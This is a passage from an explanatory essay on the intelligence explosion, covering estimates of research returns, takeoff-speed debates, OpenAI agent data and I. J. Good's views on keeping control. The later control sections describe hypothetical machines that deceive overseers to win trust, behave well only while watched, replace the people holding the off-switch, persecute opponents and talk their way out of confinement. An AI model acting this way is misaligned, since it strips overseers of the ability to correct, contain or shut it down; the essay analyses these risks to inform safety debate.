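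AI research needs a great deal of computing for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research computing for experiments in 2024, and only 10 per cent for the final training of its models. If a company gained a million machine researchers but no extra chips, most of them might spend their time waiting to run experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far research labour can replace computing power. Their baseline analysis suggested that it can do so quite easily, so an explosion could happen without more chips. But that result does not hold if researchers must run experiments as large as the biggest models, because such experiments need more computing power as the models grow. Their data were limited, and Cunningham and colleagues, who include both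 Whitfill and Wu, now call the results inconclusive.

More efficient software reduces the computing needed for an experiment of a given size, but this doesn't help if experiments have to grow with the models, because the computing saved then goes into larger models. Eth and Davidson think researchers could often avoid large experiments. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth as much computing. A large supply of machine researchers could also catch mistakes before an experiment started, stop it as soon as the result was clear, and look for improvements that need little computing.

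However, some past improvements seem to depend on scale. Tadepalli cites work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older systems with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but all but about 2.6-fold of it came from changes whose benefits grow with the size of the system. Researchers could not have achieved most of that gain with fixed computing power. This is the best evidence against an explosion on fixed hardware, though researchers who knew they would get no more chips might have looked for different improvements.

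### What the estimates show

Economists can estimate r before machines take over the research, because the formula applies to human researchers too. If software doubles every nine months and the number of researchers doubles every twelve, software doubles 12/9, or about 1.33, times for each doubling of researchers.

Eth and Davidson started from a study by Ege Erdil and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI. It compared gains in efficiency with the number of people publishing in each field, and its central estimates of r were 1.4 for image recognition, 0.8 for computer chess and 3.5 for a kind of logic problem. Eth and Davidson raised their own estimate, perhaps by a factor of two for improvements made after a model's main training and by another factor of two for new abilities that measures of efficiency miss. Their best guess for r was between about 1 and 4. The adjustments were rough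 judgements, and much of the upper end of the range depends on them.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill later estimated r for language models, and Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, built a fuller model that also takes in the first jump in speed from automation and the distance to the limits of software. The main estimates are:

| Estimate | What it measures | Central r | Range |
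|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields, adjusted upwards | none given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Image recognition | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

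Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges extend below it. Several of the estimates use the same data or methods, so they are not independent.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, worked out what Ho and Whitfill's figures would mean if machines did all the research. The group includes Hinton and Bengio as well as researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. Averaged over three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress reaches ten times today's pace after about 17 months.

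The λ of 1.40 is odd because it means that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually assume that researchers get in one another's way, so that doubling their number less than doubles the speed. With r unchanged, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months if λ is 1 and about 44 months if λ is 0.5. So r determines whether progress accelerates, but the time the speed-up would take is uncertain even if r is known.

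Chan and colleagues list other reasons for caution. All these estimates come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so gains attributed to researchers may have come from more chips. Most of the estimates measure the computing power needed to train a model, but the number of machine researchers depends on the computing power needed to run one. And the number of people who publish papers is a crude measure of research effort.

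Tadepalli addresses one of these problems by focusing mainly on the computing needed to run AI. In this model, AI has to improve in two ways at once. It has to become able to do a larger share of research tasks, or the remaining human work will delay everything else. It also has to do each task with less computing, or a fixed stock of chips will have to cover more and more tasks. The returns on both kinds of improvement have to be above 1.

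The returns in ability look comfortably high enough for an explosion at 3.45, though the range is 0.60 to 8.22. The returns in efficiency are the likely obstacle. Efficiency has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, which gives the 1.07 in the table. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities, and both conditions held in 49 per cent of them. The 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion, as Tadepalli warns, because the ranges are partly a matter of choice. The model also makes an explosion look easier by leaving out the computing needed for experiments, and harder by leaving out machines with better research judgement than any person.

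Published rates of efficiency progress differ widely. The fall in prices for running models suggests gains of about 3.2-fold a year, which would put r at 1.36, high enough for an explosion. Gundlach's figure for improvements that do not depend on scale is about 9 per cent a year, which would put r at 0.1, so low that the process would hardly get going.

Cunningham and colleagues asked whether AI was already improving itself fast enough in 2026, when people still did part of the research, for progress to sustain its own acceleration. They measured AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, and calculated that each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They then used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that AI had made them four times as productive. The index had risen by 16 points since early 2025,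 so each point represented a gain of about 9 per cent (1.09¹⁶ is roughly 4), which is below the threshold. Even this estimate is probably too high, since people tend to overrate such gains.

On these figures, the threshold had not yet been reached. But 9 per cent is an average over 16 points, and the authors think the effect is growing. If productivity had doubled over the last four points alone, each would have been worth 19 per cent, above the threshold. r could also still be high after full automation, because the result describes machines that could do only part of the work.

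Taken together, the estimates make an acceleration plausible, but they do not support Good's "unquestionably". Nor do they support Chollet's "impossible".

### What measurement would settle it

The most useful single number would be the rate at which the best AI systems get cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance, excluding savings from better chips. Tadepalli calculates that knowing this rate would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model, more than knowing everything else together would. AI companies could work it out from their own records. Cunningham and colleagues would also like them to publish how they divide research spending among staff, data, experiments and running AI researchers, and how many of their technical advances come from AI. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making such reports compulsory.

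Records alone cannot show what would happen if computing power stopped growing, because it never has. Cunningham and colleagues suggest an experiment that randomly assigns research teams different amounts of labour and computing power and compares their progress. This would be expensive with people and cheaper with AI researchers. Chips would not be much of an obstacle if doubling the number of AI researchers nearly doubled progress on the same computing budget for experiments, but they would be a major one if progress rose only when both doubled. A cheaper but weaker method is to ask research managers what they could do with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

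Even a good experiment would measure r only at the present level of AI, and Thorstad's doubts are about what happens many doublings later, so companies would have to repeat it as their systems improved. The clearest sign of an explosion would be several doublings in a row on a fixed stock of chips, each taking less time than the last. Fermi tested his pile in a similar way, pulling out a control rod a few inches at a time and checking whether the reaction levelled off. He could do this safely because he understood neutrons well enough to calculate roughly when it would stop levelling off. Nobody can yet make a similar calculation for AI.

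## Would the change be sudden or gradual?

In his first account of an explosion, in 1959, Good made a prediction about its timing that later writers mostly overlooked. He thought a mechanical brain would probably be of little real use until it came close to a "critical size". In that case the world would pass very quickly from having no very good machine to having "a great many exceedingly good ones". He concluded that work on imitating intelligence with ordinary computers was especially important, because it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

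In these few sentences, Good makes a case for a fast takeoff and proposes a policy for coping with one. His "critical size", like Turing's atomic pile, comes from nuclear physics, where a lump of uranium slightly too small for a chain reaction does not explode. If artificial brains are similar, engineers could work for decades on machines that are nearly good enough, and the public would have nothing to get used to. One more enlargement would then produce a machine worth having, and factories could soon turn out thousands.

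Good's remedy was to start the transition earlier. The programs of 1959 that played checkers or proved theorems in geometry did not need a network the size of a brain, so they might become useful sooner. But the remedy works only if machines well short of the best are of real use to people. Good himself mentioned one gradual route, suggesting that if somebody could build an artificial lobster with only 20 neurons, perhaps engineers could add more neurons until it could learn.

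### A company that improves its own tools

In late 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated in a long series of blog posts whether an AI could improve itself very quickly, a process they called "foom". The posts appear in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Hanson began by asking readers to imagine that a company called UberTool wanted them to invest. UberTool has found a set of tools that are good for improving one another, and it plans to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

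Hanson's real-life example was Douglas Engelbart, an American engineer who saw by 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart led a skilled team for years, and in 1968 it showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson knew of nobody who had come closer to the UberTool plan. Yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Its tools had not made it radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson thought this was because a good tool takes thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users, so a small team with a few brilliant ideas cannot get far ahead.

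Yudkowsky thought Engelbart had failed because his tools did too little to speed up their own improvement. He called the missing quality "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. A mouse saves a programmer time but doesn't change the brain that designs the next mouse, whereas an AI could rewrite itself. Hanson replied that he was not sure he understood recursivity and did not see why AIs would build a bigger lead than people with tools.

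Engelbart's experience is good evidence that tools which only assist their makers do not lead to runaway improvement, but it is much weaker evidence about tools that can do the makers' work.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about who would gain. Yudkowsky thought one project, or even one machine, might come to dominate the world economy. Hanson argued that the winner of a technological race finishes far ahead if success depends on a few crucial choices, but only slightly ahead if rivals can copy one another, share standards or buy parts from one another. He noted that our form of life seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth, while farming and industry spread far more evenly. He attributed this change mainly to information becoming harder to keep secret. He could therefore accept that the world economy might speed up greatly while denying that one project would dominate it.

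### The four-year doubling

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made a different case for gradual change in 2018. He argued that it is easier to build a worse version of something, and that an AI somewhat worse than a human-level one would have almost as big an effect. On his view, before anyone builds a machine that matches people at everything, somebody will have built one that almost does, and it will already have transformed the world. The worse machine will also improve itself, only more slowly. Christiano thought that history mostly supported him and named nuclear weapons as the biggest exception, which weakens his case if Good's comparison is apt.

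Christiano thought the best argument for a sudden change was the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. Groups of humans easily outcompete groups of chimps, so perhaps an AI at the level of a chimp would be nearly useless and a slightly better one could take over. He replied that evolution never selected chimps for their ability to do science. AI developers do select for usefulness, so their equivalent of a chimp would be far more useful than a real one.

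He also proposed a test, which AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, quotes. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. "Slow" is misleading, because doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, and the world economy now grows at roughly 3 per cent. Bostrom called a takeoff lasting months or years "moderate". Tom Davidson later forecast that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares such a change to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep.

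The result of the test depends largely on how fast AI's own output grows. Suppose the rest of the economy stays fixed at 100 while AI's output triples every year, from 11 to 33 to 100 to 300. Total output then doubles in the last year, from 200 to 400. Over the four years before that, it rose from about 101 to 200, just short of doubling, so the takeoff counts as fast. If AI's output grew 2.5-fold a year instead, the four-year doubling would come first.

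In a comment in *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a writer who appears to be Christiano puts the dividing line at roughly this threefold growth and says that AI's output was already growing faster. The writer had raised their estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff from 30 per cent to between 40 and 50, though almost all of that was for cases close to the line. They had lowered their estimate for a sudden leap to below 10 per cent.

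If Yudkowsky is right, the world could look fairly ordinary until shortly before one project became more powerful than everyone else. Hanson and Christiano both deny this. Hanson expects many competitors to stay close together throughout. Christiano's argument does not require that, because world output would still pass his test if a single company owned most of the growth. But he insists that imperfect machines will change the economy at an unprecedented rate and that the rest of the change will follow within years, a pace that an accumulation of small human insights would be unlikely to match.

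Christiano's test is clear, but its result may come too late. A laboratory could automate much of its research while its sales were still a tiny part of the world economy, and people could lose control of machines before any doubling showed up in the statistics. Evidence from inside the laboratories should come earlier.

### What OpenAI's agents can finish

In 2026 OpenAI began to publish such evidence. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), issued on 18 November with the subtitle "The jagged frontier", estimates how often coding agents complete the tasks that the company's researchers give them without any human help:

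| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate also depended heavily on the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, it was 79 per cent for watching training runs for problems and 25 per cent for writing the code that runs trained models.

These are large gains for seven months, but they may partly reflect changes in the tasks researchers assign, a caution from OpenAI reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). If researchers have learned to hand over the jobs that agents do well, the success rate rises even if the agents stay the same. The figures understate the improvement if researchers have instead been assigning harder jobs.

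An intelligence explosion also requires what people in the field call a closed loop, in which the AI does every step in building its successor, including deciding what to try, so that no person's speed limits the next round. OpenAI's percentages describe single tasks that a person has already chosen and explained. If a project needs five tasks of two to four hours, and success on each is independent, the chance that agents finish all five unaided is 0.46⁵, or about 2 per cent. This estimate is too pessimistic because real agents can try again after a failure, but it shows that a middling success rate on single tasks can mean a low one for a project that needs all of them.

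OpenAI's earlier report under the same main title, *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), found that people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months. High-level planning was still a minimal part of agents' output, and people still set priorities and judged which results to pursue. OpenAI also warned that the tasks hardest to automate would take up more of its researchers' time and become the new bottleneck.

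The agents still matter. By mid-August they were working 3.1 workdays for every human workday in OpenAI's research organisation. In a survey for the November report, the median researcher said they would give up 30 per cent of the team's computing power, or 40 per cent of its staff, to keep the agents.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, doubts that such figures point to an explosion. He commented on a similar chart from Anthropic, which showed the highest level of automation still at zero. He argued that delegating tasks is several steps short of automating research, and that automating research is not the same as speeding it up. As evidence, he cited ordinary software companies, many of which used AI to write nearly all their code but shipped products only moderately faster and still needed engineers. He expects people to keep doing the work that nobody can specify clearly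 enough to delegate to AI.

He may be underrating how quickly the boundary moves. Success on OpenAI's longer tasks nearly tripled between March and October, and a job that nobody can specify well enough for this year's agents may need less specifying for next year's. But his example shows that writing code was not the main constraint on those companies, and the same could be true of AI laboratories.

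The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam estimated in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (Naam, 2026) that the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. That is a much larger shortfall than the one Cunningham and colleagues' survey figures implied, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), he compared forecasts with OpenAI's internal data. For tasks that AI should complete 80 per cent of the time, the length projected from benchmark scores was 33 times the length that OpenAI's agents actually managed. Benchmark problems are tidier than most of the problems OpenAI's researchers work on.

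### A sudden drop in loss

A language model first learns to predict text, in a stage called pretraining. Its loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed these data for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and then by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

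If AI was already speeding up AI research, we might expect to see the effect in loss, but a fall in loss can have other causes. A LessWrong forum user called gw offered a more ordinary explanation in gw (2026), *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had failed for about two years to make its pretraining runs larger. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that arrived around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problem, applied two years of ordinary human ideas and used computing power that it had been unable to use before. If so, the rate of improvement should fall back in 2027 as the stored-up progress runs out, whereas a self-reinforcing process should keep the rate high or raise it further.

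Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model capable. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that loss does not depend on the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026) gives an example in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability index and o3 scored 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. Conversely, OpenAI's loss broke from its trend without a matching break in capability indexes, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR researchers hypothesized that models may differ in how well they use longer answers.

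### More chips every year

Growth in computing power is a simpler explanation for much of the progress. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the computing used to train the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or more than 15,000-fold over six years. The cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year, and the largest data centres are approaching a gigawatt of power, enough for about a million American homes.

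These figures measure what companies put into AI. AI earns some of the money that pays for the chips, which is a kind of feedback, but it depends on investors, factories and power stations. Because companies' inputs multiply every year, even a sharp rise in ability is weak evidence that AI is improving itself in a closed loop.

AI capabilities have also not kept accelerating, as a self-reinforcing process should make them do. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three of four measures. Two straight lines fitted the data best, one for older models and one for "reasoning" models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Reasoning models brought a single jump and then a trend two to three times as steep. A straight line on such an index can still mean fast growth in what models can do.

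The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist looked at the companies separately in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Many people attribute the second change to coding agents, but nobody had attributed the first to them, because agents were not good enough then. If each company's pace doubled once but at different times, the likelier cause is a single technique that Anthropic adopted later. If agents had been adding to the effect, OpenAI's pace should have doubled again.

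### What the record since 2020 favours

Good's reason for expecting a short transition has turned out to be wrong, because machines became useful long before they could design their successors. AI systems now earn money, write code and finish half-day research tasks, while people still plan the research. Unless there is a threshold ahead that current systems show no sign of, people have had years to notice the change coming, as Christiano predicted.

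Hanson was mostly right about who would gain. The lead has passed between companies, and a technique that transformed one company's models reached its rival in about a year. That is much closer to the leaking of information he described than to a single project getting far ahead of the rest. His expectation that progress would come from thousands of small insights has held up less well. Training models to reason was a fairly large single idea, and it doubled the pace of progress for whoever adopted it.

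Of the three positions, Christiano's best fits the shape of progress so far, but he has yet to be proved right about its size. His "slow" takeoff requires world output to double in four years before it doubles any faster, and output is growing nowhere near that quickly. If AI automated its own research next year while the economy was still growing at 3 per cent, the pattern would begin to look like the one Yudkowsky predicted.

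Yudkowsky can also reply that the record covers the wrong period. His claim is about what happens once the machine does the designing, and in 2026 people were still doing much of it. Christiano's view predicts smooth progress up to that point, but Yudkowsky's view is also consistent with it. The record is therefore evidence against a sudden start from nowhere, but much weaker evidence against a sudden jump once machines take over the design work.

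### Buying time

Good hoped to lengthen the transition by making weak machines useful sooner. By 2026 weak machines had become useful, and people worried about the speed of the transition wanted to slow its later stages. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the United States government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to make safety rules compulsory, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

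When Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures in November, he suggested that companies slow AI development by agreeing not to train models below a certain loss until they had reached some definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes him as saying that the figures gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, but that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this.

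A limit on loss is simple to state, but companies could evade it fairly easily. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) thought it would be good but not as good as other limits. They pointed out that somebody could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z, which would predict ordinary text badly and so might stay within the limit. A company could also improve its models through reinforcement learning instead of pretraining, which is how o3 became so much better than GPT-4o at the same loss.

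Effort has already shifted in this way at OpenAI. In August the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the computing power it used for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59 per cent in a week. An increase in computing for its other models made up about 85 per cent of the loss. The restriction may still have made research safer, but it hardly reduced the amount of research.

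Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out a broader plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants laws that require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the labs and let the government block dangerous training. He opposes a general pause but proposes waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model is allowed to help build the next one.

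The wait could slow an explosion considerably, because it sets a minimum time for each round of improvement. Suppose the first new generation takes eight months to build and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The first eight generations then take about 16 months, and all the rest take another two days. With a wait of three months between generations, the first eight take about 37 months and every later one takes at least three, so the explosion becomes a series of steps with time to inspect each. This depends on improvement arriving in distinct generations. A company that made many small changes, none of which counted as "much stronger", might never have to wait.

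David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means that companies get the government to write rules in their own interest. The suspicion is reasonable, since a large laboratory can afford assessments and resident evaluators more easily than a new one. But the wait would most burden the companies with the strongest models, including Amodei's own. Whether the plan favours Anthropic is also a separate question from whether 60 to 90 days is enough time to find out what a new model might do.

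Without waiting for a law, Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to work on security and alignment. Smaller-scale research would continue. As an experiment, the company would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a median estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days.

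So a six-week delay at one company gives the world about 5 to 7 per cent of that time. This estimate comes from a model and could easily be wrong, but a small effect is plausible because other companies keep training and Anthropic's researchers can keep collecting ideas to use in January. If gw is right, OpenAI's two years of trouble with pretraining ended similarly, with the postponed progress arriving in a rush. A delay that stops only the largest training runs may therefore make the later change more sudden, unless people use the time to make the next model safer.

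## Could people keep control?

Slowing AI down is useful only if people know what to do with the extra time. Good kept returning to that problem between 1959 and 1998, suggesting that people give machines the right aim, put a single machine under the United Nations, ask the machine itself for advice and watch its motives. By the end he doubted that people could stop the machines from taking over.

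### An aim and an owner

In his 1959 lecture, Good wanted people to give the machines the aim of serving humans, but he gave this only one sentence and did not say how to do it. Other parts of the lecture suggest that it would be difficult. He thought an automaton might "reward" itself when it found a better way of classifying its experiences, much as a child enjoys understanding things for their own sake. Such a machine would have at least two aims, serving people and understanding the world, which could conflict. For example, a machine rewarded for understanding disease might learn most from experiments that patients would refuse.

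Good also distinguished understanding from "merely behaving right". One of the best breast-stroke swimmers at his school was exceptionally intelligent but could not put into words how he swam. A teacher who trains a machine with rewards and punishments has a similar problem, because the teacher sees only its behaviour. A machine that behaves well in every lesson may have learned to serve people, or it may have learned to do whatever earns a reward. The two kinds of machine behave differently only when the teacher stops watching or rewards the wrong thing.

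By 1962 Good was also thinking about who should own the machine. He expected "properly 'motivated'" machines to give political and economic advice, partly to deal with the overpopulation they would cause by eliminating disease and the unemployment they would cause by designing efficient robots. When some people objected that a machine without pleasure or pain could not have motives, he replied that a homing missile behaves as if it had them. Because several such machines might come into conflict, he wanted there eventually to be only one, controlled by the United Nations.

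But owning a machine would not guarantee control over it. Good's robots would take orders from people, but their "brains" would probably be inside the main machines. If the United Nations voted to overrule its oracle and sent robots to carry out the decision, the order would have to pass through the oracle. The American and Russian machines he imagined would also decide for themselves to merge. This would remove the danger of war between them, but it would leave no separate machine clever enough to notice misbehavior.

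### Advice from a docile machine

Good's best-known condition, in the 1965 paper, was that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This looks circular, because people would need the machine's advice to control it but would have little reason to trust that advice until they controlled it.

Good was a statistician who specialised in updating beliefs on new evidence, and his methods show how serious the problem is. Suppose people think the machine is as likely to be docile as not, and they ask it how to control it. A docile machine always gives a convincing answer. A clever machine that is not docile gives one 90 per cent of the time, to gain people's trust. After a convincing answer, the probability that the machine is docile is 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.45), or about 53 per cent, so people have learned almost nothing about whether it is docile. If they can test the advice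 well enough that bad advice passes only 10 per cent of the time, a pass raises the probability to 91 per cent.

So the advice is worth having if people can check it. Sometimes they can, because a simple program may need only a few minutes to verify a proof that took a genius years to find. If the machine proved that its own program could never do a certain thing, people could check the proof instead of trusting the machine. But they would first have to say exactly what the program must never do, and Wiener had explained how easily people get that wrong.

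Another way to reduce the circularity is to ask a moderately clever machine that people have good reason to trust how to control a slightly cleverer one, and then repeat the process. Each machine needs to be honest only about the next. But mistakes could accumulate. If each step has a 95 per cent chance of working, the chance that the first ten all work is about 60 per cent (0.95¹⁰). An intelligence explosion might also leave people very little time for each step. In any case, Good was writing about advice from a machine that was already ultraintelligent.

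Barrat complains that people who quote Good's paragraph often leave out the condition. Some include it, as Connolly, Althaus and Skipper do in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, an essay on machine ethics. But Good himself left it out of his paper's conclusions, which describe the ultraintelligent machine as the last invention people need to make.

### Who holds the switch

Turing had mentioned turning off the power at strategic moments to keep machines subservient, and others proposed the same safeguard. Good explained why it might fail in *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970). He also put forward a plan there for "press-button peace" based on computerised cooperation between nations, so he was still willing to entrust machines with important work.

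lukeprog quotes the passage about the switch. Good imagined that the machine would recommend who should operate it. It would suggest paying them well, and it would choose older men who were not worried about losing their jobs. It would then replace them with robots, so that nobody could switch it off. It would have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed.

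The machine does not need force until the end, because people agree to everything before then, and each decision looks sensible on its own. A government that has benefited from the machine's advice on medicine and the economy has no obvious reason to reject its advice on staffing. An operator close to retirement on a generous salary will probably not resist being replaced by a robot. The switch may work throughout, but it protects people only while someone willing to use it is beside it.

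Good assumed that the machine would want to stay switched on. He did not explain why in this passage, though the drive to survive that Hawking later described would be a reason. Good also assumed that people would let the machine advise them about its own supervision. A rule against this would block the route he described, but it would be hard to apply, because advice on other subjects, such as pensions or robot factories, might also affect who is in a position to switch the machine off.

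He concluded that people must watch the "motivation" of machines, "just as we should with politicians". Voters have rival politicians and newspapers to help them, and they can remove a politician at the next election, but they are still sometimes badly surprised, because someone who behaves well without much power may behave differently after getting it. Similarly, a machine's good behaviour while people can still switch it off may not show how it would behave once they can't.

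Good also asked what would be lost if machines replaced all people. If machines cannot be conscious, he wrote, there would be "only a zombie world", complex but pointless because nobody would be there to take an interest in it. He put its value at zero. He thought this preferable to the many human societies in which most people had lived in misery while a few lived in luxury, whose value he considered negative. This argument applies only to societies that bad, so it gives no reason to accept extinction in place of a society where most people are glad to be alive.

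### Locking the machine up

If people cannot rely on the switch, they might try to keep the machine in a sealed room, where it can only answer questions. In 1993 Vinge argued that this was "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being confined to their house, with only limited contact with masters who thought a million times more slowly. He wrote that over a period of years, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free.

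At that ratio, the prisoner can do three years of planning in about 95 seconds of the masters' time. But its main advantage is that people build such a machine because they want its advice, and they cannot follow advice without letting it affect the world. If they never act on anything it tells them, they are safe, but the machine is useless to them.

Vinge's argument is strongest when the machine gives open-ended advice to people who cannot judge it. It is weaker if they limit its answers to things they can check, such as proofs. Thinking faster also can't make up for missing information. A prisoner who knows nothing about the guards may think for a thousand years without learning what would persuade them, and each attempt to find out risks alerting them.

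In 2010, Chalmers recommended building the first intelligent machines inside virtual worlds, as well as giving them appropriate values. A machine that had only ever known a simulated world would know much less about its keepers than Vinge's imagined prisoner does. But it would also know little about human diseases or economies. Before it could help much with these, people would have to tell it about them, which would gradually reveal the information they had been withholding.

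### Ethics as homework for the machine

In 1982, Good suggested that people might build the machine first and then ask it to settle ethics, but he said only that this approach "cannot be ruled out".

This makes the circle of 1965 harder to escape. People can test a piece of engineering advice by trying it on something small, but they have no comparable test for an answer in ethics. Suppose the machine concluded that people ought to let happier beings replace them. If people rejected the answer because they disliked it, they would be relying on the moral opinions they had asked the machine to improve. If they accepted it, they would disappear without being sure the machine was right.

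A machine might also work out what is right and not act on it. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* names four scientists as examples of great intelligence combined with evil behaviour, including Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's biological-warfare programme in the Second World War, and Ted Kaczynski, a mathematician who posted bombs to strangers. These examples show that intelligence does not guarantee goodness, even in human beings, who share many instincts and much of their upbringing, but four people are too few to show that the two are unrelated in general.

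Another difficulty is that, under Good's plan, people would start looking for the right goals only after they had built a self-improving machine. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) argue in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* that such a machine might become so powerful that nobody could stop it from achieving its goals, and that the result could be disastrous if those goals differed from ours. People might do better to consult a machine that was good at philosophy but had little power to act. That would be hard with an ultraintelligent machine as Good defines it, because a machine that surpasses everyone at all intellectual work is also better than everyone at persuasion and strategy.

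### Lemmings

Good's 1965 paper opened by saying that human survival depended on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. In 1998 he wrote that those were his words during the Cold War, and that he now suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He compared people to lemmings and thought international competition would keep them from preventing a takeover by the machines. He wrote this in a short biography that the IEEE Computer Society requested when it gave him its Computer Pioneer Award. The biography was not read out at the ceremony, but Barrat got a copy years later from Good's assistant, Leslie Pendleton.

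Good's reason was political, and he did not claim to have found a new technical obstacle. It reversed his 1962 hope that rival machines would merge. He was surer of the takeover than of extinction, which he only suspected. The note is good evidence of what he believed, but it is a few playful sentences with hardly any argument, so it gives little reason to think he was right.

Nations could bring about a disaster even if they reason carefully. Suppose that two countries can either race to build the machine or wait until they know more about controlling it. If people keep control, the machine is worth 100. The countries share this equally if both wait or both race, but if only one races, that country gets everything. The chance of keeping control is 80 per cent if both wait and 50 per cent if either races.

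If the countries value losing control at zero, each does better by racing. When the other waits, racing is worth 50 and waiting 40. When the other races, racing is worth 25 and waiting nothing. So both race and get 25 each, although they would have got 40 each if both had waited.

Now suppose each country counts losing control as a loss of 100. If the other country waits, waiting is worth 20 and racing is worth 0. If the other country races, racing is worth −25 and waiting is worth −50. Each country now prefers to wait as long as it trusts the other to wait too. Competition therefore does not make a race inevitable, although Good's "cannot" implies that it does. It does if governments ignore the danger, or if they recognise it but cannot check on one another.

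### Why control might get easier

Optimists doubt that the machine would want to escape. Samuel had told Wiener that a machine's intentions come from its programmer. A Lifeboat Foundation essay on ethical AIs is even more hopeful, quoting Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot*: "They're a cleaner, better breed than we are." Evolution did not give machines jealousy or ambition, so there is no reason to expect these traits unless people put them there, perhaps by accident. This is a good answer to the fear of malice, but it does not address the risk that people will give the machine the wrong aim, or that training will give it an aim nobody chose.

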